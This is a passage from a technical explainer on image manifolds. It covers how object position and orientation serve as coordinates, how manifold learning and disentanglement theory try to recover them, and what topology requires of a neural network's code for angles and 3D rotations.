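# Position and Orientation as Coordinates of Image Manifolds, and the Evidence That Neural Networks Represent Them

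## Why a few numbers can describe many images

An image manifold is the set of all images that result when a few continuous properties of a scene vary, such as where an object stands or which way it faces. The concept comes from computer vision and treats each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. A greyscale photograph 120 pixels wide and 120 pixels high has 14,400 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of 14,400 dimensions. The distance between two such photographs is the straight-line distance between their points, calculated by squaring the difference in brightness at each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root.

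Almost every point in this space is an image that looks like static. Photographs of any one object occupy a very thin part of the space, and the shape of that part lets position and orientation serve as coordinates for the photographs.

### Sliding an object

When a bright disc slides around on a black background, two numbers, the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, determine the value of every pixel. If $f_0(x)$ is the brightness at point $x$ when the disc is centred at the origin, then the image with the disc centred at $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$ is $f_\theta(x) = f_0(x - \theta)$. A small change in $\theta$ changes the image only slightly, so the images form a continuous two-dimensional sheet, however many pixels the camera has.

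A sheet of this kind is a manifold, a space in which every small patch resembles a patch of flat space, as a field looks flat to someone standing on the round Earth. Coordinates are the numbers that identify a point on the manifold, and the manifold's dimension is the number of coordinates needed. A factor is a property of the scene that varies between images. Here the factors are horizontal and vertical position.

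The sheet bends. In *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, the statisticians Donoho and Grimes calculated the distance between images of a smooth round blob in different positions, with brightness scaled so that each image lies at distance 1 from a blank one. As the blob moves away from its starting place, the distance between the old image and the new one grows at first and then levels off at √2, whereas on a flat sheet it would keep growing. It levels off because moving the blob further doesn't change the distance once its old and new positions no longer overlap, so a shift of ten widths gives the same distance as a shift of twenty.

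Wakin, Donoho and colleagues point out in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* that an object that reaches the edge of the picture frame changes its visible shape and then disappears. Every position outside the frame gives the same blank image, so the two coordinates no longer describe anything in the picture once the object is there.

### Turning an object

Rotation within the image plane varies a single factor, the angle. *Tangent Prop*, by Simard, Victorri and colleagues, illustrates this with a handwritten "3" whose image traces a curve as the digit turns. The figure assumes an imaginary picture of only three pixels so that the curve can be drawn. A full turn restores the original image, so the curve closes into a loop. The paper also gives the general rule that varying $n$ parameters produces a manifold of *at most* $n$ dimensions. The dimension can be lower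 than $n$ because some changes leave the image the same. For example, turning a plain disc about its centre changes nothing, so the loop shrinks to a point.

An object's pose is its three-dimensional orientation relative to the camera, which three numbers can describe. Two can give the direction in which the object's top points, and the third can give how far the object has turned about its own axis. Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025), in *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, call the set of images produced by varying the pose, with lighting and everything else held constant, a pose image manifold. For an object without symmetry, this manifold is three-dimensional and closed, with no edge. If the object can also change position freely, three more numbers are needed, for a total of six.

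When an object is symmetric, different poses can produce the same or nearly the same image. To study this effect, the same team took 13 computer models of everyday objects and 11 prisms, tipped each forward by 45 degrees, and rendered it at 500 evenly spaced angles as it turned about its own axis. They then applied multidimensional scaling, a method that places points in a few dimensions while preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. The chair's images formed one loop. The car looks much alike from above after half a turn, so its images followed almost the same path twice, and images of it facing opposite ways lay next to each other. A prism's images went around as many times as the prism had sides. As the number of sides grew, the images differed less and the loops shrank, until at 100 and 1,000 sides little but noise remained.

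A six-sided prism at 10 degrees and the same prism at 70 degrees give identical images, so neither a person nor a neural network can tell the two apart from the image alone. The image determines the prism's angle only up to a multiple of 60 degrees. The car's two passes round the loop are close together but do not coincide, so a sensitive enough method could still tell front from back. Mathematical treatments often exclude the problem by assumption. Wakin and colleagues, for example, assume that each parameter value gives a different image.

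### Recognition from curves of appearance

In the early 1990s, Hiroshi Murase and Shree Nayar used this geometry to build a working recognition system. Most vision programs of the time matched images against geometric models of objects, which a programmer often had to build by hand. In *Learning and Recognition of 3-D Objects from Brightness Images* (1993), Murase and Nayar proposed storing an object's appearance instead, in a form they called a hypersurface. *Visual Learning and Recognition of 3-D Objects from Appearance* (1995), their fuller account, uses the word "manifold".

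They set an object on a motorised turntable and photographed it every 4 degrees. After scaling all 90 images to the same size and overall brightness, they ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in pixel space along which a set of images varies most. They kept at most 20 of these directions out of 16,384. Each photograph became a point in this smaller space, and a smooth curve through the 90 points formed a closed loop because the turntable had made a full turn. When they also moved the lamp, the images formed a surface instead of a curve.

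To recognise a new photograph, the program placed it in the same space and found the nearest curve, which identified the object. The nearest point on that curve gave the object's angle, including angles between those in the original photographs. In the largest test, the program learned 20 objects from 72 photographs of each. It identified the object correctly in all 320 test images, and its angle estimates were off by 1.59 degrees on average.

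The imaging conditions were simple, with each object alone and unobstructed against a dark background and rotated about only one axis. Murase and Nayar noted that general pose would need three parameters and a movable light two more, and they considered manifolds with more than about three parameters impractical. Even their one-factor curves took up as many as 20 dimensions, an early sign that the number of dimensions a code takes up can differ from the number of factors it represents.

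### Three meanings of "natural coordinates"

Murase and Nayar labeled points on their curves with the turntable's angle in degrees because the turntable provided that measurement. Researchers often refer to the "natural" coordinates of a set of images, but the term can have at least three meanings.

Coordinates can mean the factors that generated the images, such as an object's rotation in degrees on a turntable or its position in centimetres along a table. Whoever set up the scene would naturally describe it this way.

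It can also mean coordinates in which equal steps cover equal geodesic distances. The geodesic distance between two images is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the manifold. *Manitest* (2015), a method for testing how well image classifiers tolerate shifts and rotations, uses this distance because shifts and rotations have no common unit. A distance computed from the raw parameters would mix pixels with degrees. Geodesic distance instead adds up the small differences between successive images along the path, so it measures both changes in the same unit.

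Sometimes these two meanings agree. For the smooth round blob, Donoho and Grimes proved that geodesic distance is a constant multiple of the distance the blob has moved. They call this match an isometry, and it holds only under particular conditions. The renderings by Beaudett and colleagues suggest how it can fail for real shapes. For the car, the distance between two images depended mostly on the angle between the two poses. For the zebra and the chair, it also depended on where in the turn the poses fell, so equal turns did not always change the picture by equal amounts.

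Finally, "natural coordinates" can mean whatever quantities a neural network computes with. Finding that a set of images has simple coordinates is no evidence that a network trained on them uses the same ones. The network could represent an angle as a position on a circle, spread it over many units that each respond to a few degrees, or discard it. Only measurements on the network can show which it does.

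### What happens inside a network

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called its activation for that input. If a layer has 512 outputs, its activation for a photograph of a mug is a point in a 512-dimensional space. As the mug slowly turns, the point moves. Each layer therefore has its own version of the image manifold, which the layer may have stretched, folded or flattened.

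Researchers usually look for a factor in an activation with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. They fit the weights so that the sum predicts the factor, without changing the network. The same method works on raw pixels in the disc example. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number, adding the results, and dividing by the total brightness, which is constant while the disc is inside the frame, gives the disc's average column. This value moves exactly in step with the disc. A probe can therefore recover position perfectly from the pixels alone, so a good score on images this simple is little evidence about the network.

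This trick fails when objects and backgrounds vary, because any other bright patch shifts the average. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, the neuroscientists DiCarlo and Cox (2007) describe the general difficulty as one of format. They rendered two faces as 14,400-pixel images with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting, and found the two manifolds so entangled that no flat boundary could separate them. The pixels contained the information about whose face it was, but a weighted sum couldn't extract it. Better formats are possible in principle, and they sketched a seven-dimensional example in which a flat boundary can separate each of five objects from the other four, though different objects need different linear views to show this. Another view of the same space lines up the objects' poses, whichever object is present.

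An activation is invariant to a factor if it stays the same when the factor changes. Simard and colleagues trained digit-reading networks towards invariance by penalising any change in the output when a digit shifted slightly. The same method covers small rotations, but it is deliberately limited to small changes because half a turn makes a 6 into a 9. An activation is equivariant if it changes in a predictable way when the factor changes. For example, a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every place in the image, so when the mug moves one step to the right, the pattern of outputs does too.

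A system can be good at recognising objects without being invariant to everything else about them. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) contrasts the influential theory that recognition requires such invariance with evidence that the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, also encodes an object's position, pose and size. Assuming invariance has caused problems in engineering as well. DietNeRF, a method for reconstructing a scene from a handful of photographs, relied on a pretrained network giving the same activation for every view of an object. *ManifoldNeRF* (Kanaoka, Tamukoh and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 100 views of a Lego model, using the image half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The cosine similarity between activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, fell to about 0.5 for some pairs of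 views. The average of the activations for a back view and a side view had a similarity of 0.96 to the activation for a view in between. This is a single example of smooth change, which is a weaker property than equivariance, but the differences between views do rule out invariance for this network and this object.

### Three questions about any network

Evidence about position and orientation inside networks can address three separate questions: whether position or orientation can be read from the activations, what shape its values trace there, and whether the network uses that shape to produce its output. All three answers were known for Murase and Nayar's program, because they had constructed the curve themselves and written the code that looked up the angle on it. In a trained network, no one constructs the curve, and answering one question does not answer the others.

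The images of the sliding disc lie on a curved sheet, yet a weighted sum of their pixels recovers the disc's position exactly. A successful linear probe therefore does not show that the points it reads lie on a straight line or a flat plane. The shape of a representation also does not show whether the network uses it to produce its answer. A digit reader might represent rotation angles as a clean loop in an early layer and still give the same answer at every angle, at least for a digit that no rotation turns into another.

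Testing whether a network uses such a loop requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes an activation while the network runs. If moving the activation a quarter of the way round the loop makes the network respond as it would to an object turned by 90 degrees, its output depends on the loop. If the output does not change, the loop may be a by-product of other computation, or the network may have a second copy of the angle that the edit did not change.

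## When position and orientation can be recovered from images alone

Murase and Nayar knew the turntable's angle for every photograph they stored. Manifold learning applies when nobody recorded the angles. It takes an unordered set of images, uses the distances between them to reconstruct the surface they lie on, and gives each image coordinates on that surface. Whether these coordinates match the object's position or angle depends on the object, how it moves, and how one measures the distance between two images.

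### Isomap

Tenenbaum (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, working with Vin de Silva and John Langford, introduced a method of this kind named Isomap. Small patches of a manifold are nearly flat, so for two nearly identical images the straight-line distance in pixel space is almost the same as the geodesic distance. For two very different images the straight line cuts across the bend in the surface and comes out too short. Isomap therefore measures only short distances directly and builds the long ones out of them:

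1. It links each image to its K nearest neighbours in pixel space, and records the length of each link.
2. For every pair of images, it finds the shortest route along the links and adds up the lengths. The total is an estimate of the geodesic distance.
3. It applies multidimensional scaling to these estimates, which gives each image a point in a space of few dimensions.

The usual illustration is a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. Two points on neighbouring turns are close together in space but far apart along the sheet. Isomap lays the sheet out flat.

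The best-known test used 698 computer-rendered images of a face, each 64 by 64 pixels, with K set to 6. The images varied in three factors, which were left-right pose, up-down pose and the direction of the light. Isomap's error stopped falling at three dimensions, the correct number, while principal component analysis and ordinary multidimensional scaling overestimated the number of dimensions. Each of Isomap's three axes correlated with one factor, at 0.99 for left-right pose, 0.90 for up-down pose and 0.92 for lighting.

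Correlations this high still allow distortion. On the interval from 0 to 1, $x$ and $x^2$ correlate at 0.97, although equal steps in $x$ produce very unequal steps in $x^2$. So the face test shows that Isomap sorted the images correctly by pose, but not whether it recovered the angles themselves. Tenenbaum and his coauthors could guarantee full recovery, given enough images, only for surfaces that flatten without stretching into a convex region, which has no holes or notches. Isomap still returns the best flat approximation it can find for other surfaces, such as a hemisphere or the surface of a doughnut.

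Donoho and Grimes asked which families of images meet this condition. They saw a problem with simply running Isomap on test images, since a failure could come from too few samples or from coarse pixels and say nothing about the motion itself. They treated images instead as functions on a continuous plane, with an unlimited supply of them, and asked when isometry holds, with one constant $c$ for every pair of parameter values:

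$$G(\theta_0,\theta_1) = c\,\|\theta_0-\theta_1\|.$$

When this isometry holds over a convex region, the images determine the parameter values up to a rigid motion and an overall scale. The recovered map of an object's positions has the right proportions, but it may be rotated, mirrored or in unknown units.

### A smooth blob

The calculation is short for a blob with brightness $f_0(x)=e^{-|x|^2/2}$. The squared distance between the blob and a copy shifted by $r$ is the squared size of each image minus twice their overlap. Each squared size is $\pi$, and the overlap is $\pi e^{-r^2/4}$, so the straight-line distance is

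$$d(r)=\sqrt{2\pi\left(1-e^{-r^2/4}\right)}.$$

For a very small shift, $1-e^{-r^2/4}$ is close to $r^2/4$, so the distance between the images is close to $\sqrt{\pi/2}\;r$. We can find the distance along the manifold by dividing the shift into $n$ small steps. Each contributes $\sqrt{\pi/2}\;r/n$, so the total is $\sqrt{\pi/2}\;r$. No detour can be shorter, because a small step of a given length adds the same distance wherever the blob is and whichever direction it moves.

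At $r=1$, the straight-line distance is 1.18 and the distance along the manifold is 1.25, a difference of about 6 percent. At $r=4$, they are 2.48 and 5.01. Moving the blob four times as far multiplies the manifold distance by exactly four but the straight-line distance by only 2.1. Isomap can therefore recover the blob's position, while a method based on straight-line distances would compress the large shifts.

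### Objects with edges

This calculation fails for real objects because they have edges. If a white disc of radius 1 on a black background shifts by a small distance $r$, the old and new images differ in two thin crescents, one on the side the disc left and one on the side it entered. Each crescent has an area of about $2r$, the disc's width times the shift. The squared distance between the images is therefore about $4r$, and the distance is about $2\sqrt r$.

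Because the distance between two images grows with the square root of the shift, many small steps add up to a longer path than one large step. If a shift of length 1 is divided into $n$ equal steps, each contributes about $2/\sqrt n$, for a total of $2\sqrt n$. With 100 steps the path has a length of 20, and with 10,000 steps it has a length of 200. The total grows without limit as the steps shrink, much as a coastline's measured length grows when the surveyor uses a shorter ruler. The images still form a continuous surface, but every path on it between two different positions is infinitely long, so the geodesic distance between them is infinite.

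Donoho and Grimes made the distances between images finite by blurring each image slightly with a smoothing function of width $h$, which removes sharp edges. As the blur shrinks, these distances grow in proportion to $1/\sqrt h$, so a quarter of the blur gives double the distance. Because all the distances grow by the same factor, their ratios converge. Donoho and Grimes therefore divided every distance by the distance between two reference images, the disc at $(0,0)$ and at $(1,0)$, and then let the blur go to zero. For the disc, the rescaled distance between two images equals the distance between the disc's positions in them.

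Each pixel in a digital camera averages the light over a small area, which blurs edges, and Isomap's output doesn't depend on the overall scale. The theory therefore predicts that Isomap will work on ordinary pixel images of a disc. On 100 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with the disc at random positions, Isomap recovered the arrangement of positions almost perfectly. The visible errors were mostly in areas with few sampled positions.

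### Which motions preserve distance

In the limit of no blur, only the motion of the object's outline matters. Let $n$ be the outward direction at a point $b$ of the outline $\partial B$, and let $\nu_i$ be the velocity of that point as parameter $i$ changes. Up to a constant factor, the numbers

$$g_{ij}=\int_{\partial B}\langle n,\nu_i\rangle\,\langle n,\nu_j\rangle\,db$$

determine the length of any small motion. An edge that slides along itself contributes nothing, while an edge that moves straight outward contributes fully. The manifold matches the parameters when $g_{11}$, $g_{22}$ and so on are all equal, the mixed terms such as $g_{12}$ are zero, none of these numbers changes from place to place, and the region of allowed parameter values is convex. For the sliding disc, $g_{11}=g_{22}=\pi$ and $g_{12}=0$ everywhere.

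Donoho and Grimes used this formula to sort simple motions:

| Motion | Isometry with the parameters? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding a disc, square or other shape with fourfold symmetry | Yes | A step has the same length in every place and direction |
| Pivoting an object about a point on its outline | Yes, for angles less than half a turn apart | The outline moves the same way relative to itself at every angle |
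| Reshaping a horizon, or the brows, eyes and lips of a cartoon face | Yes, for suitable parameters | The effect of each parameter doesn't depend on the others |
| Sliding two discs that must not overlap | Only locally | The forbidden positions leave a hole in the parameter region |
| Changing a rectangle's width and height | No | Widening a tall rectangle moves longer edges than widening a short one |
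| Bending a finger with several joints | No | The effect of one joint depends on the angles of the others |
| Moving objects that occlude one another | No | Hidden stretches of outline stop contributing |

De Silva pointed out that threefold symmetry is already enough for the sliding case. Without that symmetry, the distortion is mild. Consider a rectangle one unit wide and four units tall. A sideways step moves its two long edges, which are 8 units of outline, while an upward step moves 2 units. The measured length of a step is proportional to the square root of the outline it moves, so a sideways step counts as twice as long as an equal upward step. Isomap would turn a square grid of positions into one twice as wide as it is tall, and one fixed stretch would correct it.

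Isomap has a different problem with images of two discs that cannot overlap. Distances are correct for small motions, but the shortest path between two arrangements can have to go around the forbidden region. Isomap includes this detour in its distance estimate, which distorts the recovered coordinates. This does not happen if each disc stays in its own column. Donoho and Grimes also developed Hessian Eigenmaps, which only requires distances to match locally and the set of allowed positions to be connected.

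They noted that many three-dimensional changes of perspective produce curvature that no flattening can remove. Their positive results therefore do not cover most changes of pose in a solid object, or the rendered faces on which Isomap did well.

### Structure at every scale

Blurring makes distances usable, but the geometry still depends on the amount of blur. Wakin and colleagues studied this dependence using tangent planes, the flat surfaces that best fit the manifold around one image. On a smooth surface, the tangent plane approaches a fixed direction as one zooms in. For the sliding disc, it instead turns by about 26.6 degrees into new dimensions each time the blur's width is halved, however fine the scale. No other choice of parameters removes this effect.

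As a result, a linear approximation fitted at one level of detail fails at another. Wakin and colleagues therefore estimated position from coarse to fine, starting with heavily blurred images and sharpening them as the estimate improved. For a disc in a 256-by-256 image, their first guess was wrong by 0.15 and 0.19 in the two coordinates, in units where a pixel is about 0.004 wide. Four steps reduced both errors to less than a millionth. The same approach estimated all six position and rotation parameters of a rendered icosahedron from one noisy image, with final rotation errors below one degree. However, the procedure has to generate the image for any candidate pose, so it starts with a known parameterization, which Isomap has to find from the images.

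Occlusion adds sharp corners to the image manifold that blurring the images doesn't smooth away. When a cube faces the camera squarely, tilting it forward brings one new face into view and tilting it backward brings another, so the image changes in two unrelated ways. The same happens when it turns left or right. Rotation in the picture plane adds one ordinary direction, so three rotation parameters produce five directions of change. The count is four with two faces in view and three with three faces in view. A method that counts dimensions from nearby images would therefore give a different result at these special views than elsewhere.

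### Real photographs and other distances

Position and orientation are harder to recover from photographs with texture, clutter and changing light. Hegde, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2016), in *Learning Manifolds in the Wild*, took 400 patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a highly textured photograph, each centred at a different grid point. The straight-line distance between two patches gave almost no information about the distance between their positions, and Isomap failed to recover the grid. This is probably because fine texture no longer lines up with itself after a shift of a few pixels. All but the nearest patches are then about equally far apart, so the first step of Isomap has no reliable neighbours to link.

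Hegde and colleagues proposed comparing images with the earth mover's distance. This distance treats brightness as piles of sand and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it travels. If one image is a shifted copy of the other, moving every grain by the shift turns the first into the second. No other rearrangement takes less work, because the centre of mass has to travel the full distance. The earth mover's distance is therefore exactly proportional to the size of the shift, for any pattern of brightness, as long as nothing enters or leaves the frame. For rotations about a point away from the centre of mass, they proved an approximate version of this result that holds for small angles.

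Real photographs violate the condition about the frame, and changes in light alter the total amount of sand. Hegde and colleagues therefore replaced brightness with keypoints, distinctive spots that a standard program finds and describes in a way that varies little with lighting. They tested the method on 160 handheld photographs covering a full panorama of a university atrium in shifting sunlight. Isomap gave a poor map with pixel distances, but with keypoint distances it nearly reproduced the camera directions that 3D-reconstruction software had estimated from the same pictures. With keypoint distances, it also recovered the one-dimensional path of a photographer who took 180 pictures while walking past a building.

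These successes depend on knowledge that the experimenters supplied. By choosing the keypoint distance, they assumed that a feature's location matters and its brightness does not, which is close to assuming that viewpoint is the factor of interest. Recovering the lighting from the same photographs would require a different distance.

### Measured shapes of solid objects

Donoho and Grimes's theory doesn't cover most solid objects, so the shapes of their image manifolds have to be measured. Beaudett and colleagues, whose turning car and prisms traced repeated loops, measured such shapes in pixel space. They preserved straight-line distances because unrolling a surface discards the bending they wanted to study. On an artificial curve of known shape, their method reproduced the curve almost exactly, with an error of 0.01 on their measure of shape difference, compared with 1.26 for Isomap. Isomap's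 unrolling would have been the right operation for recovering position along the curve.

The team found curved manifolds in every case. For objects turning about one axis, they needed eight dimensions to represent the distances well, and the first three captured only about 50 to 75 percent of the variation. They then compared manifolds after removing differences in location, size and orientation. The cars' manifolds resembled one another, as did those of the dog and the zebra, and most aeroplanes formed their own group. A sofa's manifold was close to the cars' when the objects turned about one tilted axis, because the sofa's top is also a rectangle. It was not close when the team used 8,010 orientations covering all possible rotations.

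The team ran the embedding nine times on the same distances for one car, changing only the random start or the order of the images. The resulting shapes differed by about 0.5, roughly as much as many pairs of similar objects did. The first three dimensions looked much the same in every run, so the loops are solid findings, but the exact distances between objects depend partly on settings the team held fixed.

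The car's double loop also shows how Isomap can fail on a solid object. If the sampled angles are too far apart, step one will link a front view to the back view that lies beside it. A single shortcut like this, between poses half a turn apart, corrupts many of the shortest routes in step two.

Even without shortcuts, equal rotations of an object may produce unequal changes in the recovered coordinate. Lederman and Toader (2023), in *On Manifold Learning in Plato's Cave*, rendered 1,000 images of a horse on a spinning table, at angles drawn uniformly from the full turn. They used diffusion maps, another manifold-learning method, which is designed to ignore how densely the data cover the manifold. The output was a circle with the images in the correct order, but the points bunched up at two places, as if the horse had spent more time at those angles.

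The bunching came from the camera. Turning the horse by one degree changes more pixels when it faces towards or away from the camera than when it stands sideways, so the sideways images lie closer together. Running the method on the angles themselves gave an even circle, and moving the camera changed the pattern of bunching. The algorithm described the set of images correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat that as a description of the horse's motion. Lederman and Toader know of corrections for special cases, such as when there are bursts of measurements around each state, but none that works in general.

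When only one factor varies, an isometric coordinate nearly always exists, at least after a little blurring, because length along the curve of images can serve as one. For the horse, this coordinate is a distorted version of the turntable's angle, and the images alone do not contain the information needed to correct the distortion. An isometry between the images and some coordinate is therefore weak evidence about the angle.

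### Can any method find the factors?

With two or more factors, a single coordinate can also mix several of them. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its coordinates changes with only one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can find such a representation for arbitrary data from images alone, even with infinitely many images.

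Suppose, for example, that a disc's horizontal and vertical positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Convert each position to the value at the same percentile of a bell curve, rotate the pair of values by 45 degrees, and convert back to percentiles. The two new numbers are also independent and uniform, and together they still determine the disc's position exactly. But each one depends on both the horizontal and vertical positions. A disc at (0.90, 0.50) has the new coordinates (0.82, 0.82). Moving it straight up to (0.90, 0.90) changes both new coordinates, giving (0.50, 0.97).

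Suppose one program draws a disc from its ordinary position coordinates, and a second program takes the mixed coordinates, undoes the mixing, and draws the same disc. Both programs produce the same images equally often, so it is impossible to tell from the images which program made them. Yet a representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other. The formal theorem shows that infinitely many such mixings exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density.

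The theorem concerns *arbitrary* data. Locatello and colleagues stated that real scenes may have structure that a method could exploit, but the more than 12,000 models they trained gave no evidence of reliable unsupervised recovery. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats that the proof does not account for such structure. The dispute is therefore about which assumptions are strong enough to rule out the mixed coordinates and still plausible for images.

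Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, proposed local isometry as a condition for recovering the factors. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the factors, local isometry means $J^{T}J=I$, so a small step in any direction in the factors changes the image by an equal amount. The mixed coordinates of the disc do not satisfy this condition, because the percentile conversion stretches some regions and squeezes others. When the condition holds, Hessian Eigenmaps can recover the true factors up to a linear transformation.

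That leaves only linear mixtures, such as diagonal axes in place of horizontal and vertical ones. Horan and colleagues removed these with independent component analysis. Sums of independent quantities tend to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so the method searches for the axes along which the data look least like a bell curve. It works as long as the factors do not themselves follow bell curves. Horan and colleagues' theorem combines the two steps and guarantees recovery in the limit of infinite data. In a test on 3,000 images of a white square at random positions, the first step returned a linear mixture of the coordinates and the second separated them.

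For the disc, $g_{11}=g_{22}$ and $g_{12}=0$ in any rotated pair of axes, so the geometry of the images does not distinguish horizontal and vertical from the two diagonals. Only the distribution of sampled positions can do that. If the positions fill a square evenly, the directions of its sides stand out, but if they fill a circle evenly or follow a round bell curve, no pair of axes does, and the second step cannot identify one.

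The theorem also allows each factor to be recovered on a distorted scale. Horan and colleagues count a representation as disentangled even if it gives the logarithm of a position instead of the position itself. Their result therefore applies more widely, since the factors need only satisfy isometry after some rescaling and linear mixing. The theorem also doesn't conflict with Lederman and Toader's warning, because the horse's angle would count as recovered even with its false peaks.

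It is less clear whether real images satisfy the assumption. Horan and colleagues cite a theorem by Nash and Kuiper to argue that every manifold has some approximately isometric coordinates, but they acknowledge that their own result requires these coordinates to correspond to the true factors. They also say that Donoho and Grimes had covered a popular set of test images in which simple shapes slide and turn. However, Donoho and Grimes treated sliding and pivoting separately, and combining the two motions can break the isometry. For the one-by-four rectangle, a sideways step is twice as long on the manifold as an equal upward step when the rectangle is upright, but half as long when it lies on its side, so no fixed stretch of the coordinates corrects both cases. A disc or a square avoids this problem because of its symmetry.

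Horan and colleagues also tested their method on more realistic pictures. They used StyleGAN2, a network that generates lifelike images, to create eight families of pictures, each with two known factors that varied, such as a cat's pose and the colour of its fur. The method recovered both factors in all eight families. For one of the cat families, the recovered and true factors had an average correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the approach extends beyond white squares. The conditions still favoured the method, because only two factors varied and the experimenters sampled them independently and evenly.

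Later work has weakened the assumptions. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* extends the result to images that satisfy local isometry only approximately, with recovery up to a linear transformation and small errors. Another option is to require only a conformal map, which preserves angles but can change scale from place to place. De Silva and Tenenbaum had already designed a version of Isomap that can undo such maps in *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) places its conditions on how the factors produce the image instead of on how often their values occur. One such condition is that changing one factor alters the image in a direction perpendicular to the change from any other, as horizontal and vertical motion of the disc do. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) extends this approach to factors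 that depend on each other, as an object's position and orientation often do in ordinary photographs.

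## What shape a code for position or angle must have

A network represents an object's position or angle as a list of numbers, called an activation. A code for such a factor is faithful if different values of the factor always give different activations and a small change in the factor changes the activation only slightly. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) shows that a faithful code must have the same topology as the factor's range of values. Topology means the properties that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a line has ends. A factor that varies over an interval therefore produces a curve with two ends, and a factor that goes round a circle produces a closed loop.

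### Lines, patches and loops

A disc's horizontal position has a lowest and a highest value inside the frame, so one number can represent it. Two numbers can represent horizontal and vertical position as a point on a flat patch.

A continuous code for an angle that wraps around needs at least two numbers, even though the angle is only one factor. Suppose a single unit encoded the angle $\theta$ as a continuous output $f(\theta)$. The difference $f(\theta)-f(\theta+180^\circ)$ changes sign when $\theta$ increases by $180^\circ$, so it must be zero at some angle. At that angle, the unit gives the same output for two opposite directions.

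A single unit that gives every angle a different value must jump somewhere. An angle stored in degrees from 0 to 360, for example, jumps between 359° and 1°, although the two directions are only 2° apart. The pair $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ has no jump, because it places the angles on a circle. A joint that can't make a full turn doesn't need the circle. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a robot policy represents the angle of a wrist that stops at ±172.8° as an open arc.

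Several factors together can need fewer dimensions than the sum of their separate minimums. For example, if an object slides along a short track while turning in the picture plane, a code can represent both factors in a plane by storing position as distance from the origin and angle as direction. But no weighted sum of the plane's two coordinates recovers the position, because the points for each position form a circle around the origin. The minimum number of dimensions determines whether a faithful code is possible, but it is a poor guide to how easily later layers could use that code.

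### Three-dimensional rotation

Three numbers can describe an object's pose, but a faithful code for every possible pose needs at least five. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) derives this from a known result in topology.

We can picture the set of all rotations as a solid ball. Each point's direction from the centre gives the axis of a rotation, and its distance gives the angle, up to 180 degrees at the surface. Half a turn about an axis has the same result as half a turn the other way, so each point on the surface represents the same rotation as the point directly opposite. A faithful code has to join each of these pairs without making any other points meet, which is impossible in four dimensions.

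The usual formats for rotation have too few dimensions to represent every rotation continuously. Euler angles, which describe a rotation as three successive turns, jump in the same way as a single angle in degrees. Quaternions use four numbers, but reversing all four signs gives the same rotation, and no continuous rule can choose one of the two versions for every rotation.

Zhou and colleagues built a faithful code with six numbers. The three columns of a 3-by-3 rotation matrix give the directions in which the object's three axes point after the rotation. The third axis is perpendicular to the other two, so the first two columns determine the third, and the code keeps only the six numbers in those two. To turn any six numbers from a network into a rotation, a fixed formula scales the first column to length 1, removes from the second column any part that points along the first, scales what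 is left to length 1, and calculates the third column. A further projection reduces four of the six numbers to three, which gives a code with five numbers.

They then trained a small network to convert rotation matrices into each format and tested it on 100,000 random rotations. With five or six numbers, no error exceeded 2 degrees. With quaternions, Euler angles and a third common format, most errors were below 25 degrees, but some reached 180. In another test, networks estimated how far an aeroplane-shaped cloud of points had turned. About 95 percent of errors were below 5 degrees with six numbers, while about 10 percent were above 25 degrees with Euler angles. The five-number code did worse than the six-number code in this test, so using the fewest possible dimensions isn't an advantage in itself. The five-number code's extra projection may distort the training signal.

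In these experiments, the networks had to represent rotation in an output with few dimensions. A hidden layer with hundreds of units has far more than the five dimensions needed, so the bound is mainly useful for interpreting probe results. If pose appears to occupy only three or four dimensions of a layer, the images covered only some of the possible poses, the object has a symmetry, or the code is discontinuous or gives different poses the same value.

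Many image sets cover only some poses and so can need fewer dimensions. Zhang, El-Gaaly and colleagues (2015), in *Factorization of View-Object Manifolds for Joint Object Recognition and Pose Estimation*, note that views from a turntable form a circle, which fits in two dimensions, and views from all around an object form a sphere, which fits in three. Symmetry also lowers the minimum number of dimensions. A plain bottle looks the same however far it has turned about its own axis, so its pose is just the direction of that axis, and three dimensions are enough. A plain rod with identical ends needs four, because it looks the same when pointed in opposite directions, so those directions must share a point.

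### Why harmonics appear

Topology determines that an angle traces a loop, but the loop could be a flat circle or a tangled curve through hundreds of dimensions. We can say more if the similarity between two activations depends only on the difference between their angles. Measure similarity by the dot product, which multiplies the two activations number by number and adds the results, and let $s_1$ be the similarity of activations one step apart. For four angles spaced 90 degrees apart, the similarities form the matrix

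$$S=\begin{pmatrix}s_0&s_1&s_2&s_1\\ s_1&s_0&s_1&s_2\\ s_2&s_1&s_0&s_1\\ s_1&s_2&s_1&s_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moving to the front. A matrix with this pattern is circulant. The principal components of the activations come from the eigenvectors of $S$, which are the lists of numbers that $S$ multiplies by a constant and otherwise leaves alone. For a circulant matrix, we can find them without knowing the similarities. Take $n$ evenly spaced angles $\theta_j$ and multiply $S$ by a cosine wave that repeats $k$ times per turn:

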